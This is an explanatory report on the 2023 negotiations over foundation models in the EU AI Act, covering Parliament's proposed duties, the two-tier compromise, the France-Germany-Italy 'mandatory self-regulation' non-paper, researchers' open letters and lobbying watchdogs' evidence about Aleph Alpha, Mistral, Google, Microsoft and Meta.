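# Researchers, civil society and lobbying watchdogs in the fight over foundation models in the EU AI Act

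## What was the fight over foundation models about?

The fight was over whether the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, should bind the companies that make foundation models or only the companies that put them to particular uses. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models underneath products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. By the autumn of 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were negotiating the final text with the Commission's help, and the talks nearly collapsed over foundation models. France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers to regulate themselves. Parliament wanted binding duties, as did many AI researchers, digital-rights groups and campaigners against corporate lobbying.

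### Models and uses

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a very broad body of data, often billions of words or hundreds of millions of images from the internet, and that other people can then adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University popularised the term in 2021, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023). In mid-2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 powered ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a language tutor from Duolingo and an assistant for blind people, whereas a bank's model for predicting loan defaults does only that one job.

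Companies that build such products on someone else's model are called downstream developers. Some use the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to it, while others download a copy if the maker has released one openly. Many also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. They usually have no say in how the maker built the model, and a flaw in it can affect every product built on it.

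The Commission's 2021 draft had no provisions for foundation models. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, as the law firm Allen & Overy explained in *European Union* (2021): a few uses were unacceptable, high-risk ones such as law enforcement carried heavy requirements, and the rest carried few or none. General-purpose AI has no specific purpose that would place it in a risk category, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). Madiega's *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (2023), a note for Parliament's research service, reported scientists' warning that this was a loophole, because the Act would govern the application but not the underlying model.

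Governments had seen the problem before the public did. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how successive presidencies of the Council, which rotate every six months, handled it. Slovenia proposed in 2021 that general-purpose AI should stay outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. In 2022, France instead proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet every high-risk obligation. France was therefore the first to steer the Council towards regulating general-purpose AI, some eighteen months before it led the resistance.

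OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. This surprised EU legislators, Gstrein and colleagues write, and a drafting problem became a political one.

### What Parliament wanted from model makers

Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b set out duties that providers would have to meet before putting a foundation model on the market, whether they sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it as a service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

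The European Parliament's adopted text would have required a provider to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document any that remained. The provider could use only datasets whose sources and possible biases it had examined. The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and the provider had to show this by methods such as evaluation with independent experts. The provider also had to save energy (once technical standards existed), run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Its documentation and instructions had to enable downstream developers to meet their own obligations, and it had to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

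Makers of models for generating text, images, audio or video also had to make clear that people were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

The requirements were the same whatever the model's size or capability, so a small company with one modest model faced the same ones as OpenAI. Many of them were also open-ended. For example, nobody could tell from the text what level of interpretability was appropriate.

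Within weeks, more than 150 executives replied with an open letter to the Commission, Parliament and the member states, titled *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) in its German version. They warned that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily whatever their use, and would impose disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks on developers. They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad, investors would take their money out of European models, and a productivity gap would open between the two sides of the Atlantic. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and all three founders of Mistral AI, a young French maker of foundation models. Nobody from Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, is on the list. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*,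 one of the organisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister and by then a part-owner of Mistral and an adviser to it.

The executives accepted that transparency in development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release all deserved consideration, but they objected to writing these requirements into law. They wanted the law to set only broad principles, which an expert EU regulator would apply and keep adapting in dialogue with business. This probably explains the unexpected signature of Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had himself proposed rules for foundation models.

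The effect of the rules on small companies was especially contentious. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, told Fortune that "the Googles of this world" had "an armada of lawyers" and would cope, while start-ups might think twice about doing anything in Europe.

### Two tiers

A compromise proposed in October 2023 addressed that complaint. The three institutions were by then in trilogues, the closed negotiations in which they settle the final wording of a law. The digital-policy group Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reported that the Commission orally suggested a "two-tier compromise solution" at the session of 2 and 3 October. All foundation models would follow basic good practice, such as documentation and testing, and a smaller group would face heavier obligations, such as outside audits.

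According to Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023), the trilogue of 24 October ended with agreement in principle that "high-impact" models would come under a new AI Office inside the Commission, although nobody had yet defined "high impact".

Spain, which held the Council presidency, produced a draft on 5 November. It would require every provider to supply technical documentation on what its model could and could not do, and to prove that it respected copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) also lists red-teaming before release, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who should decide which models counted as the most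 powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

Parliament had given up a good deal, because its original text made no such distinction between models. Kohn and van Neerven note that the stricter tier would have fallen mainly on leading providers from outside Europe. Europe's start-ups would have been spared the worst of the burden, at least until they caught up, which makes the revolt that followed harder to explain as simply a defence of home industry.

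### The breakdown

On Friday 10 November the negotiators met at technical level to discuss foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate. Inside the Council, France and Germany, with support from Italy, had turned against the tiered approach. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss who was in the room, recalled giving the Act a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance at that moment. Five days later he again put the odds at even.

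The three governments set out their alternative in a non-paper, an informal position paper used in negotiations. They circulated it on Saturday 18 November, and the press had it by the end of the weekend. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) is short, and its exact terms matter because both sides later described it imprecisely.

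The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process. The one mandatory element was the model card, a document that developers would have to publish for each model, with the information needed to understand how it works, what it can do and what its limits are. The contents would follow developers' own best practice, and the governments gave as examples the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. They suggested that an AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code.

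The three governments wrote that "no sanctions would be applied initially". A sanction system "could" follow only after an observation period of unspecified length, and only if a developer repeatedly breached the transparency requirements, someone reported the breaches, and the developer failed to correct them. An analysis and an impact assessment would also have to come first. The governments rejected two tiers of rules outright, so the most capable models would have had the same duties as the least capable.

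The main reason Germany, France and Italy gave was that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the inherent risks lie in the application. They also argued on economic grounds that Europe needed rules under which its own companies could emerge and compete, without unnecessary administrative burdens, and that the EU already had laws on data protection and online platforms. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Ministers in Paris and Berlin had been naming Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha as the companies they had in mind, and both companies were lobbying against rules on models.

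Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, dismissed the plan as lofty principles without any external check or sanction, and asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. The criticism is right about enforcement but a little unfair about external checks, since the governance body might have done some.

The camps disagreed less about disclosure than about risk reduction and penalties. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compared the positions on 1 December and found transparency requirements in Parliament's text, Spain's proposal and the non-paper (Stanford CRFM, 2023). But Parliament wanted a law, backed by penalties, that required developers to reduce their models' risks, while the three governments asked developers only to describe their models and put off the penalties.

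### Towards 6 December

"This is a declaration of war," a Parliament official told Euractiv, in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). But the Council's voting rules favoured France, Germany and Italy. The Council passes laws by qualified majority, which takes population into account, and it was unlikely to reach one for statutory rules without three of the largest member states, according to Table.Media's *MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023).

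The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. Its text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the final Act's term. All makers would produce model cards, and models with a "systemic risk", identified at first by computing power, would be subject to further measures. Accounts of those measures differ. Kohn and van Neerven describe additional monitoring obligations, while TIME, which had seen the proposal, describes only a non-binding code of conduct. Negotiators met on 21 November and used the text as the basis for further talks, but did not agree to it.

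Another technical meeting, on 27 November, made no progress on foundation models. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Parliament's negotiators were now willing to accept a code of conduct, provided that it came with some basic obligations. They still wanted binding rules for models with systemic risks, covering cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. Spain, speaking for a divided Council, would not go beyond codes of conduct. The member states' ambassadors were to discuss a revised mandate on 1 December.

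That left the trilogue of 6 December. Spain's presidency ended with the year, and negotiators needed a deal by about February for the Act to pass before Parliament dissolved for the June 2024 European elections. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading the negotiations, had reserved the whole day "and, if need be, the whole night". The talks ran until 8 December, when they produced an agreement.

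### The other side

Supporters of binding rules had different reasons for joining the fight. Among the AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that exempting foundation models went "completely against the European values of protecting the public". A group of experts sent the German government a warning letter on 28 November. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had been calling since before Parliament's vote for the Act to cover general-purpose AI.

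The rights and policy groups worried more about harm to people from systems already in use. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, had criticised the Act for treating AI as a product-safety issue and neglecting fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, came to the dispute from its work on how automated decisions affect people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, stressed that faults in a model spread to everything downstream developers build on it.

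Lobbying watchdogs focused instead on how companies influence the people who write laws. Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, had been tracking the technology industry's lobbying on the AI Act since well before the non-paper. LobbyControl, a German group, does similar work, covering lobbying in Berlin as well as Brussels.

Not all businesses supported the three governments either. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include makers of foundation models, opposed a two-tier regime, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. Most small companies get their models from others, so they would have borne the duties under a law that regulated only applications.

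## Why did researchers and civil society want rules on the models themselves?

On 28 November 2023, eight days before the decisive trilogue, a group of AI researchers published an open letter urging the German government to accept binding rules on foundation models. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. So did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Bengio and Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, who took the opposite side. Marcus quoted the letter at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*.

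The signatories wanted the law to require providers to address severe risks in the model itself. They strongly advised against self-regulation because one careless provider could release an unsafe model, which might be enough to endanger the public even if every other provider kept to a voluntary agreement. In a passage that Bareis quotes, they warned that if the governments dropped foundation models, a weakened or failed Act "would be regarded as a historic failure".

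The date also comes from Bareis, who links to the letter's website. The Dutch trade magazine Computable describes a letter to Berlin from Bengio, Hinton and others. This is almost certainly the same letter, because it has the same addressee and the magazine's paraphrase follows the passages in Marcus's post almost clause by clause. The website also collected signatures from the public, and Bareis asked fellow academics to add theirs in a mailing list post, *Help against watering down the AI act!*

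Several other letters were circulating. A few days earlier, Bengio, Hinton and Marcus had signed one to policymakers in general, supporting the tiered approach. It contains most of the economic argument. On 26 November the AI4People Institute, a Brussels body concerned with AI ethics, sent *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. The philosopher Luciano Floridi led the signatories, who did not include Bengio or Hinton. Hinton had also signed a letter of 24 October about the dangers of AI in general. It called on governments everywhere to make companies liable for foreseeable harm from their most advanced systems, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023).

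### Who can fix a model?

In the letter to Berlin, the signatories argued that only a model's maker knows its training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely vulnerabilities. They concluded that the severe risks "won't be mitigated at all" unless makers reduce them.

In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute conceded that application developers can make factual mistakes rarer and will always have to deal with the risks of their own use. But it argued that if the training data is biased, the model will produce more discriminatory output whatever those developers do. The institute also held that nobody can properly test for cybersecurity or predictability at the application level alone.

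Suppose a model has learned from its training text to rate a CV slightly lower when it shows a career break for raising children. Two hundred small firms rent the model through an API and build recruitment software on it, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk. Each firm has to test its own product, but some miss the bias, and none can inspect the training data. A firm that finds the problem might delete any mention of the career break before the CV reaches the model, but the model may still infer the break from the dates of employment. If each firm spends €20,000 on this, together they spend €4 million, and the flaw is still in the model for the next customer. A rejected applicant who complains will go to the employer or the software firm, because she has never heard of the model's maker.

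The model card in the three governments' non-paper might have helped the 200 firms by telling them sooner what to look for, but the maker would have had no duty to correct the model. Parliament's text would have imposed that duty. The firms would still have had to test their own software, but they would have started from a better model.

When there are fewer models, a flaw in any one of them spreads more widely. Wil van der Aalst, a professor in Aachen and chief scientist at the software company Celonis, told Computable that one language model might come to dominate as Google did in search, where it has more than 90% of the market.

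Opponents replied that risk depends on how a model is used. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, compared foundation models with a programming language in a statement that Willison (2023) reposted. He argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language, even though people can write malware in it. Bitkom, a German digital trade association, made the more modest point in its press release *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that a model maker cannot foresee, or fully prevent, the effects of the applications that others build.

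Bitkom is right about that. If a recruitment firm decides to reject every applicant below a certain score, it would be unreasonable to hold the model's maker responsible for that decision. This is a good argument for keeping the duties on applications, but a poor one against duties on makers, because the bias in the example was there before anyone used the model. Mensch's comparison is even weaker, because a C program does what its programmer wrote, whereas a foundation model comes with behaviour it has learned from data the programmer has never seen.

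The reply also fails when someone misuses a general chatbot directly. The Future of Life Institute gave the examples of instructions for writing malware, building weapons and spreading pathogens. These cases involve no high-risk application, so a law that places its duties on such applications would not cover them.

### Who would pay?

The November letter in favour of tiers challenged the companies on cost. It argued that training a high-impact model is so expensive that strict rules would cover fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each with a capitalisation above $100 million. Without such rules, it warned, the thousands of European businesses using those companies' models would become "liability magnets". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance was making much the same complaint, and the Future of Life Institute cited the alliance as an ally with 45,000 member businesses.

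Some of the best support for this argument came from the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 start-ups and small companies and agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on applications. In its statement of 30 November, the association conceded that companies building high-risk products on poorly documented models face a liability risk they "cannot adequately manage" (German AI Association, 2023). It expected many of them to give up on the technology and others to turn to model makers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal claims, which would do little to help Europe's start-ups. The association therefore favoured a clearly defined list of minimum duties for model developers. It rejected the stricter tier, but its position on the basic tier was closer to the researchers' than to the non-paper's.

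The opponents' main economic argument was that compliance costs protect incumbents. Mistral's adviser Cédric O wrote that rules on foundation models might be "the final nail in the coffin for European technological sovereignty", as The Innovator's *News In Context* reported. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank that doesn't sell AI models, shared part of this worry. In *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, it argued that imposing every duty in full on all providers, regardless of size, would strengthen firms already far ahead, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

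DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023) of 23 November, which national trade associations co-signed, cited Commission data suggesting that a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single product. But that is the cost of putting an AI-enabled product on the market, so it falls mainly on the companies that build applications. The non-paper would have left those companies with all their duties and less help from the model makers. The figure is a reason to lighten the Act for small businesses, and if anything it supports moving some of the work to the model makers.

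On 1 December, Stanford CRFM proposed a compromise in which every commercial provider would publish a transparency report with 14 standard items, and it roughly estimated what each item would cost the provider. It rated eleven as "minimal cost", including the computing power used, the model's size and its performance in evaluations, because developers already collect this information for their own business. The other three, rated "some cost", were the data sources, a summary of the data, and the risks and the steps taken against them. These ratings are informal and leave out legal costs, which might be the largest expense when a company discloses where its training data came from. Stanford CRFM could not confidently estimate the cost of its stricter tier, which included outside audits and reports of serious incidents, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model.

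According to The Innovator, Bengio, Nicolas Miailhe of the think tank The Future Society and others also predicted in *Le Monde* that compliance would become a "trust label" and a competitive advantage for European model makers. Nobody had evidence for this in 2023, and the European companies that were supposed to benefit did not believe it.

The industry's argument about costs was good against Parliament's uniform duties but much weaker against two tiers. The campaigners had largely accepted this before the breakdown. The Future Society published a detailed proposal for tiers, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), on 27 September, a few days before the Commission suggested its own version in the trilogue.

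### Where to draw the line

The critics had a stronger case on how to decide which models belong in the upper tier. Bitkom objected that a model's size is no measure of its risk. DigitalEurope thought that nobody could measure "high-impact" at all, and the German AI Association found a threshold based on computing power impractical and inflexible. Google (2023) was less critical in an October paper on the tiered approach, writing that if there had to be an additional tier, it should depend on performance, meaning the model's overall capabilities.

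A fixed threshold for computing power goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) pointed out that Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released two days after the political deal of December, matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks although it was much smaller. The comparison has limits, because GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model. Computing power may still help a regulator judge which new models are likely to be the most capable.

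In an email that Marcus paraphrased, Bengio acknowledged that the criterion was imperfect and wanted regulators to refine it over time, but thought that some criterion was far better than leaving foundation models out. Stanford CRFM preferred to measure a model's effect on society, for instance by the number of users or of applications built on it, and to let the AI Office set and change the threshold. But a new model has no users on the day of its release, when a dangerous capability would first matter.

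So the objection about size is valid, but only against rules that sort models by size. It doesn't support the non-paper, which would have treated all models alike. If small models can be as risky as large ones, one could just as well conclude that the strict duties should apply to more models.

### Open-source developers

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, had raised a different objection while Parliament was still working on its text. In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION and its co-signatories warned that new requirements for foundation models could stifle open-source research, which they considered essential to safety because outsiders can study open models. Hahn reported in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that they supported regulation but wanted it to be moderate.

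Another argument concerned competition. Groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience had brought together hundreds of researchers to build large models without a big company behind them. Such volunteer projects have no compliance department and often no revenue.

Parliament's duties on foundation models covered these developers too, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) had asked in its trilogue recommendations for a definition of general-purpose AI that expressly included open-source software. LAION's objection was therefore a strong one, at least for small research projects, and Stanford CRFM's compromise addressed it by exempting students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. The objection is less persuasive for a well-funded company that releases a powerful model openly. Openness lets outsiders look for flaws, but testing before release is even more important because the company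 cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### The case against codes and model cards

In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute gave several reasons for doubting that codes of conduct could replace legal duties. It argued that companies can choose which parts of a code to follow, that a code provides no clear way to detect or remedy a breach, and that customers who depend on a few large models cannot punish the makers by leaving. Its example was X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation without the Commission being able to stop it.

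The institute also thought that making model cards compulsory would change little, because Google researchers had introduced them years earlier and many companies already published them. The cards contain the developer's own assessment, which no outsider checks, and documenting a bias does not remove it.

However, the institute exaggerated the three governments' position when it wrote that they wanted to exempt foundation models from regulation "entirely". Their non-paper would have made model cards mandatory and left open the possibility of sanctions later. This also makes the comparison with X imperfect, since the code X left was voluntary from the start. Still, with sanctions so remote, a company could have broken its code for years without penalty.

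Floridi and the other signatories of the AI4People letter also argued that a code without enforcement rewards companies that gamble on spending little, at the expense of those that take it seriously. If each company or sector writes its own code, the resulting patchwork is harder to supervise and more expensive to follow. This is perhaps the best of the arguments, because it should appeal to careful companies as much as to campaigners. The letter also shows how hastily people were writing that month, since it asks for the Act "in its original form" even though the Commission's original proposal contained nothing on foundation models.

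Legislators can put a duty and its penalty into law and leave the technical details to a code. This answers the strongest argument for codes, which was that nobody yet knew how to test a foundation model well and that a code is easier to revise than a law. Parliament's appeal to "appropriate levels" of interpretability showed that testing was still poorly understood.

### Present harms and extreme risks

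Bengio and Hinton had become known for warning about very dangerous future systems, but critics of the industry with quite different concerns made a similar demand for rules on models. In April 2023, the *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023) argued for such rules on the basis of harms that general-purpose models had already caused. Researchers from the AI Now Institute in New York, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Mozilla Foundation were among those who wrote it, and more than 50 others signed it. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, these risks pass to a wide range of companies and products, and nobody can deal with them effectively at the level of the application. The brief also opposed an exemption then under discussion, which, the Mozilla Foundation explained, would have let developers avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

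Both groups wanted the law to cover the makers of models, but they had reasons to disagree about which makers. People who fear catastrophic misuse care most about the few most capable models, and a two-tier system suits that concern well. But a small model can discriminate as badly as a large one, so the April brief called for a broad definition that went beyond chatbots, with scrutiny throughout a product's life. The compromise that Bengio, Hinton and Marcus defended in November did more to address catastrophic misuse than discrimination. Marcus, however, was hardly driven by fear of superhuman machines. His post about the letters lists misinformation, cybercrime, new bioweapons and bias, and qualifies its only mention of runaway AI with "if it's really a thing".

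Other organisations joined in once the three governments' position was known. Amnesty International, in *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations*, criticised them for endangering the whole law. Open Future called "mandatory self-regulation" a contradiction in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. The *Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, issued from Vienna by the Digital Humanism Initiative, said that self-regulation had already failed with social media. Stanford CRFM's survey of positions lists the Ada Lovelace Institute among the groups that argued firmly for requirements on foundation models.

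The campaigners also claimed public support, with some exaggeration. In its newsletter *Save the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute contrasted the three governments with "over 80% of the European public polled". YouGov had polled 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain for the campaign group Control AI. According to Davies, in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, over 80% supported making the companies that create AI models legally liable for damage. Support for regulating foundation models was lower, at more than two-thirds.

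In the last days of the talks, European Digital Rights' priority was the use of AI by police and migration authorities, which was the subject of its statement of 29 November and a coalition letter of 8 December. Much of this technology, such as facial recognition, does a single job and is not a foundation model, so even the strictest version of Parliament's Article 28b would have done little for someone the police had wrongly identified. But Parliament's negotiators had to settle both subjects with the same governments in the same session, and they could easily have had to concede on one to get what they wanted on the other.

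## What did the lobbying watchdogs find, and how strong is their evidence?

The watchdogs established that technology companies had far more access to EU lawmakers than civil society did, and that ministers in Berlin and Paris were very open to Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. They also argued that this access weakened the law, but that is harder to show because the governments had their own reasons to want what the companies asked for.

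### Who met whom

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* appeared on 17 November 2023, a day before the three governments circulated their non-paper. For meetings in Parliament, the group used records scraped on 12 October by Parltrack, a database of parliamentary information. The records contained 51,846 lobby meetings, 12,924 of them from 2023. The researchers counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and sorted the lobbyists into categories such as industry, civil society and academia. To learn what the companies wanted, the group used freedom-of-information requests, especially to the Swedish government, which had received the companies' papers as a member state.

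MEPs had reported 277 meetings on AI in 2023, and two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in the period from 2019 to 2022. Civil society had about one meeting in ten. The imbalance was greater at the top of the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings on AI were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten of those meetings.

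Corporate Europe Observatory used these Commission figures for the 86% industry share it quoted in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* during the December trilogue. By March 2024 it was quoting 78%. LobbyControl (2024), in its German report on EU lobbying, gives the numbers behind the lower figure. In 2023, 93 of 120 meetings were with companies and their associations, and 21 were with civil society. This count apparently covers the whole year, while the earlier one stopped in the autumn. If both counts used the same categories, industry had only nine of the 23 extra meetings, and civil society also had nine. The Commission may therefore have been listening to the two sides more evenly in the last weeks of the year, when the dispute over foundation models was at its worst.

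The counts have other limits. They cover every subject in the Act, including the rules on high-risk uses that worried Uber and Spotify. Industry was also divided, since the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted duties for model makers. The requirement to publish meetings did not extend to all MEPs until the end of 2023, so Parltrack could not have captured every meeting.

LobbyControl calculated that 78% of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own lobby meetings, on all subjects, were with business. One can object to making policy this way, as LobbyControl does, but it means the ratio for AI is not a sign of an exceptional campaign.

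Parliament's record is a good reason not to measure influence by counting meetings. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the vote in June, and Parliament then adopted the strictest of the three institutions' texts. Corporate Europe Observatory still thinks the companies partly succeeded, because Parliament dropped the lead negotiators' March suggestion that systems like ChatGPT should count as high-risk. Lobbying may have caused that change, but the text that followed was strict enough to provoke the executives' letter.

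### What Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for

The companies' papers are better evidence than the meeting counts because they contain actual demands. According to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". By September, with Parliament's text under discussion, the companies were arguing about details.

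Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for a high-risk use. Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach as more targeted than the Council's, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and exempt models not placed on the market. The US government had similarly suggested in an August non-paper that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

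All three companies opposed disclosing copyrighted training data. Microsoft called the requirement "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it unnecessary and difficult to implement, and Meta argued that the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Google and Meta objected to reporting on environmental impact, while Microsoft wanted to limit this reporting to energy efficiency. Microsoft wanted the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI to cover only images, audio and video, and Google wanted it to cover only deepfakes, so both proposals would have exempted chatbots that produce only text.

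Meta sent the member states a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' four-column format. Three columns showed the positions of the three institutions, and the fourth, meant for the agreed text, contained "Meta's suggestion". Few campaign groups could afford to produce such a document, and officials who are short of time may welcome ready-made wording.

In October the companies' positions diverged. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft proposed that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models". It was thus prepared to accept rules for a handful of models, probably including those of its partner OpenAI, if all the others were exempt. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the extra tier for advanced models, which it compared to inspecting how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. The three governments' non-paper, which rejected tiers altogether,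 was closer to Google's position than to Microsoft's.

Corporate Europe Observatory sees the date of Microsoft's paper as a clear sign of inside knowledge, because the first public report of the tiered approach came on 17 October. Microsoft may well have had a source in the talks. But The Future Society's plan for tiers was already public, and Open Future also found out what the Commission had said in private, so a competent lobbyist could have learned of the idea in several ways.

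The papers show what the companies wanted, but *Byte by byte* does not trace any of their sentences into a Council draft.

### Aleph Alpha in Berlin

In March 2024, just before Parliament's final vote, Corporate Europe Observatory published joint research with LobbyControl and Observatoire des Multinationales, a French group that investigates large companies. The research shifted attention from Brussels to the national capitals. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that the start-ups' lobbying had "tipped the scales".

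Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economics minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing. In August the government invited the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, to its retreat at Meseberg, where he met the whole cabinet. LobbyControl also obtained the company's lobby papers, in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate the applications of AI models and not the models themselves. The German government took the same position in the non-paper.

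Twelve meetings in six months is a lot for a start-up, but the number can't be compared with other groups' totals because German ministries do not publish their lobby meetings, as LobbyControl itself complains. AlgorithmWatch or an association of small software firms may have had one meeting or ten in the same period.

The German lobby register makes the access look even more remarkable. Aleph Alpha declared lobbying costs of €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023, and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time staff (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH*, 2025). *Lobbyreport 2024* (Eschmann and Lange, 2024) notes that Microsoft's German subsidiary declared €3.05 million for the year to June 2022, more than 75 times as much.

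Companies fill in the register themselves, and at least one figure in Aleph Alpha's entry is probably a mistake. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2023) shows that when the company first registered, on 17 August 2023, it listed 51 to 60 people working on lobbying, perhaps a count of all its employees. But even if the later figures are too low by half, a company with one part-time lobbyist does not get to the chancellor through its lobbying budget. It seems more likely that ministers wanted to meet Germany's best-known AI company, and that the company used the opportunity.

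Andrulis was openly satisfied with the result. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him as saying, "A lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line." In MLex's *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*, he called earlier drafts "much worse". But in January 2024 he also warned that the Act could divert founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). These remarks confirm that Aleph Alpha got much of what it wanted, but they don't show whose work brought it about.

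### Cédric O, from minister to Mistral

Mistral had about 20 employees in 2023, and a former minister, Cédric O, spoke for it. He advised Emmanuel Macron on the digital economy from 2017 and was France's secretary of state for digital affairs from 2019 until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the introduction to a parliamentary hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026).

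Corporate Europe Observatory lists the contacts that followed. Just over two months after it was founded, Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. In September 2023 O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined a government committee on generative AI, alongside representatives of Google and Meta.

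The most striking evidence is a post that Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote after the dinner. He said that for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state announce a decision based on it the next. If he was right, this is an example of actual influence, which is rare in this literature. But Polu was not speaking for Mistral, and he does not mention the AI Act in the quoted passage.

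The watchdogs also accuse O of changing sides. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. A year later he helped organise the executives' letter against Parliament's text. In the French Senate, the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly accused him and Mistral of trying to weaken the Act, PYMNTS reported.

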